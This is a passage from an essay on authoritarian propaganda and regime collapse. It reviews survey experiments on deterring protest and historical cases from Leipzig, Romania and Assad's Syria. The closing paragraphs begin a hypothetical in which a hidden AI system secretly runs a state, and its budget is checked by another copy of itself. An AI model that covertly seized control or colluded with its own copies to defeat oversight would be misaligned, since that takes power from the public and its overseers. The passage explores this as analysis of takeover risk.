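The poem lowered the attitude index by 0.313 and the editorial by 0.203, but the gala report lowered it by only 0.053, which could easily be chance. All three messages lowered willingness to protest by similar amounts (0.067, 0.084 and 0.059). The editorial attacked a critic of the government in language that recalled the Cultural Revolution, so it could have frightened people simply by threatening them, but the gala report contained no threat. If the gala report really deterred people about as much as the editorial did, the editorial's threat can't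 have added much. With about 150 people in each group, though, the experiment wasn't precise enough to show that the three effects were equal.

Huang's article reports no measure of how strong the participants thought the state was, so signalling remains his interpretation of the results. People who start thinking about emigrating might also lose interest in protest for that reason alone. The 2018 experiment with Chinese internet users, which used a milder mix of messages, found no overall fall in willingness to protest, so the figure of 0.069 should be read with some caution.

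### Venezuela and Turkey

Looking strong is easy for China's government under Xi, but it was much harder for Venezuela's in 2020, because the economy had collapsed and many citizens doubted that Maduro would last. In *A difficult test for hard propaganda*, Lutscher and Donnay (2025) asked Venezuelans in an online survey to compare propaganda images with more neutral official pictures and to rate them.

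Respondents saw the propaganda images as conveying more strength. The researchers had expected this to depend on whether respondents already thought the government was strong, but it didn't. After seeing the images, respondents also said they would be less willing to join a protest but felt more motivated to challenge the regime. These responses are compatible, since someone can want a government gone more than before and still think it is a bad time to act. Huang found the same combination but did not measure perceived strength.

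In *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues compare the Venezuelan results with experiments that members of the same team ran in Turkey and the United States. Among opponents of the Venezuelan government, images that emphasised its coercive power reduced stated willingness to protest by six to seven percentage points.

The researchers ran two experiments in Turkey. The first had 2,312 respondents and took place in late 2022, a politically quiet time. The second had 3,974 and took place in April and May 2023, during a closely fought election campaign. Some respondents watched a three-minute government video called "From Gallipoli to July 15th, Turkey is impassable", which linked the Ottoman defence of Gallipoli to the defeat of the 2016 coup attempt. In the second experiment, others watched a video of a nationalist march with scenes from Turkish history.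 The control groups watched slides of nature. The researchers counted respondents as opponents if they said they were unlikely to vote for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, as slightly more than half did.

In 2022 the video made opponents less willing to protest, again by six to seven points. In 2023 the same video had a smaller effect that was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the second video had no clear effect either.

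Opponents still reacted to the videos, which made them considerably angrier and more anxious in both experiments. The researchers had predicted that anxiety would keep people at home and anger would send them out, and they found some evidence for the effect of anger. Perhaps anxiety mattered less in the spring, when opponents could see crowds at opposition rallies and knew they would have company. That would fit Kuran's view of protest better than a view in which people respond only to the government's strength.

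But the weeks of campaigning had also filled Turkish television with material like these videos, so viewers may have learned nothing new from one more, as with the portraits in Abu Dhabi. The second sample contained too few older people, and nervous opponents may have avoided a political survey at election time. The researchers prefer the mobilisation explanation, but they can't rule out the others. The strong emotional reactions in 2023 make it hard to believe that viewers had become numb.

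Some opponents may have said they wouldn't protest because they thought the government was running the survey, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. In 2022, half of the opponents who saw the video believed that the government was running the survey, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw the nature slides. In 2023, 61 per cent of opponents who saw a video suspected the government, so the fall should have been at least as large, but it vanished. The researchers also found broadly similar results among people who suspected the government and people who didn't.

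The videos also made the government's supporters feel more strongly that they belonged to their society. Lutscher and colleagues report that core supporters became more willing to join pro-government protests, especially during the campaign. The feeling of belonging rose somewhat even among opponents, presumably because they are patriots as well. Part of the effect of a video about Gallipoli is therefore ordinary persuasion, whereas the claim about Assad's skill in pharmacy is an empty signal. Any comparison with the Syrian cult has to allow for this difference.

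### The United States in 2020

Black Lives Matter protests spread across the United States after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. President Donald Trump's administration published pictures of him that resembled the propaganda of authoritarian governments. From 12 to 16 June, researchers showed 1,019 American adults pairs of official pictures. One picture showed Trump striding out of the White House with his officials and the country's top general, another showed him addressing security forces, and the third was a conventional shot of him at his desk in the Oval Office.

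Trump's opponents saw more strength in the picture with the security forces than in the one at the desk, but it made them more willing to protest, by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Looking strong was therefore not enough to deter them. The picture with the officials made them more willing by 8 points. Trump's supporters, few of whom were thinking of protesting against him anyway, became neither more nor less willing.

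A display of strength can apparently convince people that a regime is strong without deterring them from protesting, because deterrence also depends on what they would lose if the protest failed. In the signalling model, the citizen who learned that the regime was strong stayed at home because she would lose 4 if she protested and the protest failed. An American who joined a legal march might lose an afternoon. When people have almost nothing to lose, even a small chance of success is worth taking, and nothing stops them from acting on the anger that the picture causes.

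The question format may have exaggerated the effect. Respondents saw two pictures side by side and said how willing each one would make them to protest, and some were probably marking the picture they found more offensive. The Venezuelan experiment also asked people to compare and rate images, but there the same tendency would have made deterrence harder to detect, so its finding of deterrence is a little more convincing.

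### Warnings in Vietnam and reversals in China

Governments also publish propaganda about protests, usually to portray the protesters as criminals or foreign agents. Trinh and Truong (2025), in *A Warning from Above*, surveyed 950 people in Vietnam to find out how such messages reduce support for protests. They found that the messages may work more by convincing people that the government intends to punish protesters and has the capacity to do so than by lowering people's opinion of the protesters.

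This supports the general idea that a message can deter without persuading. It doesn't support Huang's version over the sceptic's, because a signal of strength reveals capacity, a threat reveals intention, and the finding covers both. An article that calls protesters criminals is a very plain threat. The study also relies on separating the two routes statistically, which requires strong assumptions, as it did in the Chinese research on beliefs about others.

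China's reversal of its "Zero-COVID" policy at the end of 2022 allowed an unusual test. For almost three years the government had enforced lockdowns and mass quarantine and constantly praised the policy. Protests broke out in November, and in early December the government dropped nearly all the restrictions and began to praise reopening. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people that month, using real reports from Xinhua. One group read only a hard message in favour of reopening, full of stiff slogans and commands. Another first read a hard message from November, in which Xi called for unwavering commitment to Zero-COVID, and then the reopening message. Two more groups read softer versions that cited medical experts. The control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

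The researchers asked everyone to imagine a seven-day local lockdown and say how likely they would be to protest against it. On a seven-point scale, people who had read the two contradictory hard messages were 0.230 points less willing to protest. Those who had read only the hard message for reopening were 0.088 points less willing, which could be chance. Neither kind of soft message had a clear effect.

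Of the messages in these experiments, the contradictory orders come closest to the absurdity that interested Wedeen. A government that demands total commitment to a policy in November and to its opposite in December shows that it expects obedience whatever it says. When the softer messages contradicted each other, they just made people think less of how the government had handled the epidemic. A government that reverses its expert advice looks wrong, but it may still look in command if it was giving orders.

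Yang and Zhu think that the reopening message failed to deter people because it also gave them permission to protest. If Beijing has ordered everyone to reopen, a resident protesting against a local lockdown can claim to be on Beijing's side. People who read only this message did think the state was more likely to see such a protest as rightful. The explanation is plausible, and it points to a risk for any government that issues loud commands, since citizens can quote them at its own officials. But the two messages' effects on willingness to protest differ by only 0.142, and the standard error of that difference must be around 0.09, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that one message deterred people more than the other.

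### Where displays seem to deter

The table puts the results on a common scale where possible, with 100 points from the least to the most willing to protest.

| Place and date | People compared | What they saw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, published 2016 | 123 residents | Portraits flashed too fast to notice | No clear change in compliance or support |
| China, April 2016 | 598 internet users | A poem, an editorial or a report on a gala | −7 points |
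| Venezuela, 2020 | Government opponents | Images of coercive power | −6 to −7 points |
| United States, June 2020 | Trump's opponents, from a sample of 1,019 | Trump with security forces, or with officials | +5 or +8 points |
| Turkey, late 2022 | Erdoğan's opponents, from a sample of 2,312 | A patriotic video | −6 to −7 points |
| Turkey, spring 2023 | Erdoğan's opponents, from a sample of 3,974 | The same video or another | No clear change |
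| China, December 2022 | 3,314 internet users | Contradictory commands, or the reopening command only | −4 points, or −1 (could be chance) |
| Vietnam, published 2025 | 950 respondents | Messages attacking protesters | Less support for protests |

Displays of power deter people mostly when protest is dangerous and little organised opposition is visible. The effect fades when opponents are already mobilised, and it can reverse when the law protects them. Lutscher and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion from the three countries they studied, and the Chinese results of 2016 fit it. If it is right, displays of power are best at preventing protests that were already unlikely.

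The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the table makes it look. Only the Turkish pair compares the same country at two times. The American test took place where protest is legal and in a month when millions were protesting, so we can't tell whether the law or the crowds reversed the effect. A similar survey in a quiet month would help. Venezuela fits only if we count 2020 as a calm year in a very unstable country. In China, the contradictory commands deterred people at a time when the state's power was being challenged, within weeks of the most widespread protests since 1989.

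The experiments report averages, so it is also unclear how a fall of seven points would affect actual protests. An average can drop because people who would never have protested became even surer that they wouldn't, in which case turnout stays the same. It can also drop because the few people who would have gone first, who are rarely typical of the population, decided to wait. In Kuran's example of ten people, that could reduce the number of protesters from nine to none.

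Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, in countries where the prediction itself might get them into trouble. Yang and Zhu reply that this hardly matters, because a government that can make people lie about their intentions has what it needs. That would be true of lies told in public, but neighbours never see an anonymous survey answer, so it can't discourage them from dissenting.

### Watching and performing

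In all these experiments, participants were spectators who looked at a picture, a video or a text for a few minutes and answered questions straight afterwards. This is a fair test of Huang's theory but only a partial test of Wedeen's, because none of the participants had to praise anybody.

One group in Huang's experiment did see others perform submission, in a photograph of the sign put up by staff at Chinese state television and in the editor's poem. Its willingness to protest fell about as much as that of the group that read a bland report on a gala, so seeing people grovel doesn't seem to have added anything. This is at most weak evidence, because Huang showed the poem and the photograph together and had only about 150 people per message.

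In a more recent experiment, described in PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds*, participants said what they thought of strong leaders who bypass parliament and elections. They then learned either that support for such leaders was fairly common or that it was somewhat unpopular, and answered again. Their answers moved towards whatever they had been told, and even some who had strongly rejected the idea became more accepting of it. This resembles the effect of hearing that Putin was unpopular. The experiment tests how people respond to others' opinions, but participants only received a sentence about a survey, without seeing a public display.

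The wine-tasting experiments came closer to performance, because participants gave in to the group, but the researchers then measured how participants treated a dissenter. A test of Wedeen's claim would have to measure whether people who had gone along were more obedient the next time.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A game with an invented ruler could reproduce the main features of a dictatorship without making people praise a real dictator, which would be unethical. Suppose ten players earn money in each round, and an administrator takes a third of it. If at least six players challenge him, he is removed and the players keep all their earnings. If fewer do, he fines the challengers, as long as he has enough money to enforce the fines. At first the players don't know how much money he has.

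The researchers would then randomly vary what happens before each round from group to group. In some groups, the administrator announces the size of the fine, which is a plain threat. In others, he buys a huge, useless banner that a poor administrator couldn't afford, which is a signal. In a third set, each player types a sentence calling him the finest pharmacist in the room, alone and without knowing whether anyone else is doing so. In a fourth, players read the sentences others typed but don't type any. The remaining groups play without any of these steps.

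This alone would show which treatment reduces challenges, but not why. A player who has to type an absurd sentence may take it as a signal that the administrator is rich. So in half of the groups, the researchers would tell everyone exactly how much money he has and what the fine is. The banner and the threat should then have no effect, because players would learn nothing new from them. If players who type the sentence still challenge him less often than players who don't, the best remaining explanation is the discipline Wedeen describes. The researchers could also pay players for correctly guessing how many others will mount a challenge. If reading other people's praise lowers these guesses, it works as Kuran would expect.

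Halfway through, the administrator would publicly run out of money. Players who had held back because of a threat or a signal should challenge him in the next round. Players who had been trained by typing praise should take longer, though they might instead be the angriest and challenge him first.

Such a study would need about 250 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as Huang's. The difference between typing praise and reading it might well be half that size, and halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed, to about 1,000 per condition. Because players in the same game also influence one another, the study would need even more people.

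An hour of typing is very different from twenty years of marches, so a failure to find discipline in the game would be weak evidence about Syria. A better test would use real rituals that some people escape by chance. For example, if a school had drawn lots for places in a parade, a researcher could find its former pupils years later and compare how many of those who performed and those who watched had joined a protest. The two sisters in Damascus aren't a fair comparison, because the poor health that exempted one of them from marching could also affect how she behaves.

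## Does unbelieved rule last? 1989 and the fall of the Assads

Kuran's theory implies that a government which people only pretend to support is brittle, but looks solid until just before it falls. In *Now out of Never*, he argues that Eastern Europeans who hid their dislike of communism gave their governments an "aura of invincibility".

Others think that such governments can last for decades and usually fall for reasons that have little to do with belief. Julian Waller, a political scientist writing for the Modern War Institute soon after Bashar al-Assad fell, warned against treating Syria as proof that dictatorships are generally fragile. The Syrian regime had lasted about sixty years from the Baath Party's coup of 1963, almost twice as long as the average democracy outside Europe and North America. Russia's government has survived heavy casualties, economic isolation and an armed rebellion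 since 2022.

Both sides can be right about how long these governments last, because a brittle government can survive for years without a shock. They disagree about what can bring one down. Kuran thinks it can be enough for people to learn that others privately disbelieve too, while Waller looks for the loss of an army, an income or a foreign protector.

### Leipzig

In June 1953 half a million East Germans revolted, and the government put down the uprising by force. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). People in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December.

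The authorities meant to end the marches on 9 October. A week earlier they had brutally broken up a crowd of 10,000, according to the news site Rappler. Now they brought in tanks and water cannon, and the hospitals stocked up on blood. A local newspaper had printed a letter in which the commander of a paramilitary unit made clear that his men were ready to use violence. *9 October in Leipzig*, an online history, describes the letter as commissioned, though it looked like a reader's own opinion. The Stasi, the secret police, expected 30,000 people, but up to 70,000 came.

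On 9 October 1989, officials at the Interior Ministry in Berlin watched Leipzig's Monday demonstration on a live video link without sound. Tens of thousands of people seemed to them to appear from every corner within a quarter of an hour. In *Zur Leipziger Montagsdemonstration vom 9. Oktober 1989*, the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle writes that he thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the security forces' will to act. The 8,000 men on duty had no order from Berlin to intervene, and they eventually withdrew.

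Nearly every account gives the figure of 70,000, but the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp calls it "clearly wrong" in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* and blames careless handling of data. The exact number matters less here than the surprise of the officials in Berlin, which did not depend on a count.

Many East Germans learned from West German television that people had marched and gone home unharmed. Eight days after the march, the party's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post, according to DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany*. On 6 November more than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later.

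The marches took place in the same city on the same day each week, so anyone could compare one Monday's crowd with the last. Someone who had stayed at home on 2 October because he expected only a few thousand marchers had a much better estimate of the crowd's size a week later. This is the tipping process in Kuran's threshold model, spread over several weeks. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann interprets the marches as also revealing how malign the government was, which would mean that some marchers had disliked it less before they started marching.

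After 9 October people knew both that others would come and that the police might not shoot. Either could explain why the crowds kept growing. But the people who marched that evening had good reason to expect violence, so the police's restraint can't explain why so many turned up.

### Ceaușescu's last rally

Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania allowed so little opposition that protest began in a church. The government planned to evict László Tőkés, a pastor from the Hungarian minority, from his parish in the western city of Timișoara on 15 December 1989. *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall, 2000) describes how a few hundred of his parishioners gathered to protect him and members of other small churches brought the crowd to more than a thousand by that evening. These churchgoers already knew and trusted one another, while most Romanians could not safely trust anyone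 outside their own families.

The government responded with displays of power. On the morning of 17 December it sent soldiers to parade through Timișoara with flags and patriotic songs, and the townspeople threw stones at them. Troops opened fire later that day and killed almost a hundred people. Party officials then toured the factories to deny what had happened. At one, an official told the staff that drunken fascists and hooligans had devastated the city, and that even the children had been drunk. Many workers hadn't known how bad the violence was until he denied it. By 20 December the city was on general strike, and as many as 100,000 people, almost a third of its population, were in the streets.

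Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest for the next day. He seems to have been thinking of August 1968, when he condemned the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia from the same square and the crowd sincerely cheered. According to *21 decembrie 1989* (Hall, 2009), officials assembled almost 100,000 workers, hand-picked from the city's main factories, and television showed the speech live. A few minutes in, viewers heard screams and shouts of "Timișoara!" and saw Ceaușescu stop, looking stunned. The station cut the broadcast. When it resumed, he announced an increase in the minimum wage. That evening the station showed the speech again with cheering dubbed over the shouts.

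The crowd probably didn't start the disturbance at the rally, though the rally is famous as the moment when a captive crowd turned on its ruler. Hall thinks demonstrators outside the police cordon were trying to get in, the police used tear gas against them, and people inside took advantage of the confusion to shout. In other accounts, a firecracker set off the disturbance, and nobody has established who threw it. So we can't tell how many of the hand-picked workers had been waiting for a chance to shout and how many were just running away.

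This may not have mattered to viewers at home. The live broadcast showed the whole country at once that some people had stopped obeying, which the crowds in Leipzig had needed weeks to show. Protests spread that afternoon to Brașov, Sibiu, Cluj and Târgu Mureș, though Hall grants that no one can measure how much the broadcast contributed.

Ceaușescu was still in power after the broadcast, and that night his forces killed several dozen more people in Bucharest and other cities. He fled the next day, after army officers, some apparently acting on their own initiative, had pulled their vehicles back from the square around his headquarters. An officer inside the building recalled that the secret police there were heavily armed, but that the army's withdrawal surprised them. Hall concludes that the army's "arbitrary and anarchic defection" was the key to the collapse. A court of the new government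 had Ceaușescu and his wife shot on Christmas Day.

Waller points out that the collapses of 1989 depended on outside events, such as the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to let his allies go. This explains East Germany well, since the Soviet army had crushed the revolt there in 1953. It explains Romania less well, since there were no Soviet troops there to withdraw. But in both countries, the crowds succeeded only once armed men stopped opposing them.

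### From the old cult to the good life

Hafez al-Assad's death in 2000 would have been a good time for hidden opponents in Syria to show themselves. Under his cult, Syrians had been told he would lead "forever", and his heir was an eye doctor whose training in London had ended when his brother died. Nobody rose up, presumably because Syrians knew that the army and the security services were still there.

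Bashar al-Assad presented himself differently from his father. Wedeen's second book on Syria, *Authoritarian Apprehensions* (2019), describes his first decade in power as a time of shopping malls, cappuccinos and optimism. His wife Asma led supposedly independent charities that lent money to villagers and trained young entrepreneurs. People still chanted for the president, but the government now also offered something many of them wanted.

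In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Bashar told the *Wall Street Journal* that Syria was "outside of this" because he was "closely linked to the beliefs of the people". Syrians took to the streets just weeks later, according to Project Syndicate's *Syria's House of Cards*. Protests broke out across much of the country in March, Bashar's forces shot at the protesters, and civil war followed.

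Damascus and Aleppo, the two largest cities, stayed mostly quiet at first. Wedeen thinks uncommitted people there could have tipped the balance, and she asks why they didn't. According to Daniel Neep's review of her book in MERIP, a magazine about the Middle East, she doesn't think class, sect, brainwashing or even coercion adequately explains it. She argues that these people were attached to the good life they had been promised and kept hoping for it after the government started killing protesters.

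She adds that constant contradictory stories made it easier to avoid taking sides. For example, the opposition celebrated Ibrahim Qashoush as the author of a popular protest song and said that loyalists had murdered him and slashed his vocal cords. State television said that he hadn't written the song and was an informer whom the opposition had killed. A shopkeeper in Damascus could open his shop as usual without believing the television, as long as he felt unsure enough about both stories.

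This explanation is plausible but hard to check. Neep notes that the book contains less direct observation than Wedeen's earlier work and draws much of its argument from films and television comedies, without reporting how particular Syrians reacted to them. Some people may also have stayed quiet for ordinary reasons. *Syria's House of Cards* suggests that well-off city people, many of whom had businesses to lose, looked down on the rural protesters.

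If Wedeen is right, Bashar's Syria is an imperfect test of whether a regime can last when its citizens don't believe in it. The citizens in her first book performed a loyalty they didn't feel. Many of those in her second, however, partly wanted what the regime offered and feared what might replace it, so a government that lost them would lose some real support.

The uprising counts against the view that exposing hidden opposition is enough to bring a government down. From 2011, everyone in Syria knew that millions of people rejected the president, and knew that everyone else knew it too. Rebels held whole provinces. Yet Assad kept Damascus for thirteen more years, with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from September 2015, the Russian air force.

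### Twelve days in 2024

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked government lines west of Aleppo. The most detailed account of what followed comes from a senior officer who spoke to New Lines Magazine for *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*. He was living abroad and hoping for a settlement with the new authorities, so he had reason to blame others, but lower-ranking soldiers gave the magazine similar accounts.

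The Syrian army had expected an attack for weeks but had done little to prepare. That morning, four rebels in army uniforms walked up to a guard post on a strategic hill, asked for water and killed the men there. Rumours of a general offensive spread, small drones appeared overhead, and soldiers abandoned more than 40 miles of the front. Aleppo fell within about three days, with little fighting in the city. The rebels had not planned to get so far so fast. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Why Assad's fall took the world by surprise*, they did not realise the road south was open until resistance in Aleppo collapsed.

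Assad's army gathered more than 30,000 men near Hama, but some got orders to withdraw and others to fight. Between 20,000 and 30,000 rebels advanced against at least 60,000 troops. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

A soldier in a Republican Guard brigade overlooking the presidential palace finished his second watch at half past two that morning and went to bed. "I didn't care who was coming after me," he told New Lines. At six, a bearded man with a gun woke him and asked about Bashar al-Assad. The soldier didn't understand the question at first, but he cursed Assad, his family and his regime. The man laughed, told him Assad had gone, and asked if he wanted to work with the rebels. He said yes, and soon he was riding through Damascus on the back of the man's motorcycle.

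The soldier had carried out his duties to the end, and anyone inspecting the brigade that night would have found him at his post. This is roughly what acting "as if" looks like in an army. Such obedience was enough for a parade or a quiet watch, but the government now needed men who would risk their lives for it.

### Who left first

The three main explanations for the collapse are that people dropped their pretence of loyalty once others did, that the army was unpaid and demoralised, and that Russia and Iran withdrew their protection. These explanations differ on who should have deserted Assad first, so the order of desertions can partly distinguish them.

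In Syria, the front lines crumbled first, and people across the country began to rise up as the rebels moved south, according to the Middle East Institute. Assad was already in Moscow by the time a shopkeeper in Damascus could safely take down his portrait. If the regime had fallen mainly through a cascade of people abandoning the pretence, as in Leipzig, we would expect crowds to have formed in government-held cities and shopkeepers to have taken down portraits while the army was still intact.

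If bad pay drove men out of the army, ordinary soldiers should have left first, and they should have started leaving some time before the end. Ordinary soldiers had in fact been leaving for some time. New Lines puts their last monthly salary at barely more than 20 dollars. In an interview republished by Portside, the Syria scholar Joshua Landis puts monthly pay at 10 dollars for enlisted men and 30 for officers, and says that officers sent many soldiers home so that they could feed their own families. The brigade by the palace had lost more than half of its roughly one thousand men by September, because no one who took leave came back. By the end, over 30,000 young men from Assad's own Alawite community had dodged conscription.

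The army's poverty doesn't explain why the regime fell when it did, though, since soldiers had been poor for years. It also doesn't fully explain why senior commanders stopped trying to defend it. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, observes that they began to form new defensive lines and then became completely passive, although loyal units could probably have held Damascus for a while. He thinks the tipping point may have been their sense that Assad could no longer get foreign help.

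The timing supports him. In the spring, Iranian advisers had left the brigade near the palace. Hezbollah's fighters left the northern Latakia front in September, when Israel stepped up its attacks on Lebanon. The Iranians in Aleppo began evacuating their headquarters a week before the offensive, and the Russian advisers there had already planned to leave, which the Syrian troops didn't know. Syria was also unusually dependent on such help. Waller cites estimates that Iran alone provided up to 50 billion dollars over a decade.

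Assad's army was in serious trouble in 2015, and Russia's intervention rescued it. When the army was in trouble again in 2024, no ally rescued it. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2024 the army was poorer and Assad had lost more of his supporters. But it is hard to believe that he would have fallen in twelve days if Russia had bombed the road to Hama as it had bombed rebel areas in 2015.

Still, foreign backers and Syrian soldiers were also watching one another. Middle East Forum's *Assad's Army* reports that Hezbollah sent some fighters to Homs and the border, but they went home when they saw that the Syrian army was crumbling and that Iraqi militias weren't coming. Iran's foreign minister blamed the Syrians, saying Aleppo would not have fallen if the army had "done its job", according to The Nation (2024). He would hardly have blamed Iran, but he may have been right that his government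 had little reason to reinforce an army that was running away. The army also had little reason to fight without reinforcements.

So there was a cascade, but it spread through the army and its allies. Suppose a lieutenant is holding a hill with 15 men. If the units on either side of him stay, he is fairly safe and can expect punishment for leaving. If they run, the rebels will surround him and nobody will be left to punish him. Whatever he thinks of Assad, he therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and a rumour or an absent commander can change his mind within minutes. Hall made the same point about Romania, where officials and soldiers also acted on what they expected one another to do. This is Kuran's mechanism, but it depends much less on hidden opinions, and it explains the speed of the collapse better than pay or patrons do.

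Wedeen's own explanation puts the army and the regime's backers first. According to the summary of *Forever Has Fallen* (2025), change came because the backers withdrew their protection and the regime's "deeply demoralized army collapsed". In *Syria in the Moment*, an essay published by Allegra Lab the same year, she adds that the rebels were disciplined and well supplied, and that people who had ambivalently supported Assad in 2011 were exhausted by his cruelty and theft. She describes a portrait from the early 2020s of the president's family strolling through the ruins of the war in spotless, preppy clothes. Syrians of many kinds were not fooled by it, and it had become hard to imagine things being worse.

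Even the scholar who did most to show how symbols sustained the Assads explains their fall largely in terms of troops and foreign protection. This is consistent with her earlier argument, since she never claimed that the cult could work without force behind it. But her account of exhausted supporters better explains why nobody came out to defend Assad than why the front broke. The merchants and officials who had lost patience with him mostly did nothing for twelve days. *Syria's House of Cards* mentions one of them, the industrialist Samer al-Dibs, who had represented the regime abroad and lost his seat in parliament that July after 17 years.

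The speed of the collapse also counts against the strongest version of Wedeen's earlier claim that performance trains people to obey. A powerful habit of obedience should have been visible in the army, whose members had been drilled more thoroughly than anyone else in the country. But they deserted within days of seeing that they could, which fits Huang's view that people obey a government because they think it is strong. Some soldiers in the brigade by the palace kept standing watch out of habit, and its commanders stayed in their offices until the last evening, but this did nothing to stop the rebels.

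Sincere belief might have made a difference at this point. A government can use threats to make people march and pay soldiers to stand guard. Once it can no longer threaten or pay, it depends on those who would fight for it anyway, and Assad seems to have had very few. Three days before the regime fell, a Syrian told a contributor to the Journal of Democracy's *Hope and Fear in Syria* that "no Syrian even in his own army wants to die for Bashar al-Assad".

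### What people say afterwards

That remark is better evidence than most of what people said a week later, because Assad was still in power when the friend made it. After 8 December, Syrians celebrated by chanting that "forever" had fallen, and many said they had always hated him. Many surely had, but it had just become safe to say so, and in some places dangerous to say anything else.

The soldier in the palace brigade shows the difficulty. He was an Alawite from the coast, and an armed stranger asked him about Assad with no introduction. Like the soldiers in M's regiment, he had to guess which answer the man wanted, and he guessed correctly. He may also have meant every word, since he had been cold, underpaid and unwilling to fight, but neither the rebel nor anyone reading about the exchange can tell whether he did.

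Kuran expected people who join an opposition late to describe themselves as long-standing members. They have a reason to do so, as a summary of *Now out of Never* explains, and their stories then encourage others to join. Preference falsification therefore continues after the regime falls, but people now exaggerate their opposition to it instead of their support. This makes the old government look more hated, and its fall more inevitable, than either may have been.

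Some simple arithmetic shows how little a later survey could settle. Suppose that 90 per cent of people in a city say they always opposed the former president. If all his real opponents say so, the figure could mean that 80 per cent opposed him and half of the others are now pretending:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

But it could equally mean that only 50 per cent opposed him and four fifths of the others are pretending:

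0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig, in the former East Germany, at the end of 1990. A large share remembered believing, a year earlier, that their own participation could make a difference. Lohmann objected that the potential for hindsight bias was "mind-boggling", because respondents already knew the protests had succeeded. Opp replied that the surveys were a better guide to what protesters had thought than her mathematical model. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the memories were accurate, and they can't be compared with what people would have remembered if the protests had failed.

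People can also have reasons to claim they never believed. After the Second World War, Hermann Göring told the Americans examining him before his trial at Nuremberg that hardly anyone had really believed the Nazis' racial "nonsense". Syria in Transition's *Syria's Lucifer effect* (2026) presents this as the cynicism of a careerist, but as a prisoner Göring also had reason to say it.

Even single events are hard to reconstruct. In the spring of 1990 a Romanian newspaper introduced Nica Leon, a worker who had supposedly shouted down Ceaușescu at the rally. It didn't mention that he had been arrested as a suspected "terrorist" three days after the rally. By 1993, when Leon had fallen out with the opposition, a journalist described him as a man who had yelled under cover of the uproar and run away. Hall could not establish whether Leon had shouted first, or why he had shouted.

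People's actions before they knew the outcome are more reliable evidence. Soldiers who failed to return from leave in the summer of 2024 took a risk, because Assad still looked secure. But their desertion shows only that they didn't want to serve. They may have had no strong opinion about his right to rule.

### Whether complicity bound anyone to the regime

Wedeen's idea that complicity keeps people obedient has two versions, and each makes a prediction about 2024. If complicity works through guilt, people should have found it hard to turn against a government they had helped. If it works through fear of revenge, those who had done the worst things should have fought hardest to keep that government in power.

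Guilt doesn't seem to have held many people back. Syrians who had chanted that Assad would rule forever turned the word "forever" against him within hours. This supports Lawrence's doubts about complicity.

Assad's officials had more reason to fear revenge. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Bashar al-Assad to death in his absence, as AFP's *Syria sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia over atrocities* (2026) reports. In November the state news agency SANA announced the opening of a trial of 26 senior figures, only two of whom were present. If such men had expected to face a court, they had a strong reason to defend Damascus, but most of them fled. Complicity gave them a reason to avoid capture, and escaping served that purpose at least as well as fighting for Assad.

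The rebels made it easy for lower-ranking soldiers to surrender. They opened centres where former soldiers could register with the new authorities, and the man on the motorcycle gave his passenger food and money and told him to go home to his family. They also approached communities that had supported the government. One of these, the Ismaili Shia minority, seems to have been won over or at least not to have resisted, according to RUSI's *Syria's rebels had strengths* (2024). Fear of revenge can keep people behind a ruler only while they expect his enemies to take it, so an opponent who credibly offers mercy can weaken the ruler's hold on them without defeating anyone.

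The mercy did not hold on the coast, where armed men killed Alawites in March 2025. Alzoubi (2026), in *Alawite massacres trials*, records that in September and October 2026 a court in Aleppo delivered thirteen verdicts over this violence. Alawites who had stayed loyal to Assad because they feared his enemies now had some evidence that their fear was justified. But the killers targeted Alawites as a community, so one who had dodged the draft or refused to chant for Assad was in danger along with one who had run a prison.

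Syria's courts have dealt with only a tiny part of the complicity in the Assads' rule. The judiciary had charged several dozen people by November 2026, including some accused of crimes committed since the fall, according to Alzoubi's *Syria: a map of trials since the fall of Assad*. *Syria's Lucifer effect* argues that judges, nurses, taxi drivers and countless others helped to sustain the repression, and that the bigger problem for most Syrians may be "the informant who still lives next door". It calls for research into what such people thought they were doing. The trials have so far revealed little about this. Abdulghany (2026) complains in *A Verdict with No Public Record* that the court that condemned Assad had still not published its reasons three months later.

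The large number of accomplices probably weakened their tie to the regime. If a government implicates a hundred officers in a massacre, its successors can punish all hundred, and the officers know it. If it makes millions of people hold up placards and report on their colleagues, no successor could try them all, so each can reasonably expect to be left alone. But anyone who informed on a neighbour now has good reason to say that he always hated Assad, and some of these informants were themselves informed on.

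## Would a hidden AI ruler need to be believed in?

Assad fell because he needed soldiers who would fight for him and had very few. An AI system that secretly governed a country through its existing institutions might need far fewer people, and citizens would not have to display loyalty to it.

Suppose a hidden AI system decides what the state does, while parliament, the courts and the ministries keep all their formal powers. The finance minister presents a budget that the system drafted. An opposition member doubts the figures, so a committee checks them with another copy of the same system. Parliament passes the budget and the president signs it. Humans have signed every document, and nobody has broken a law.

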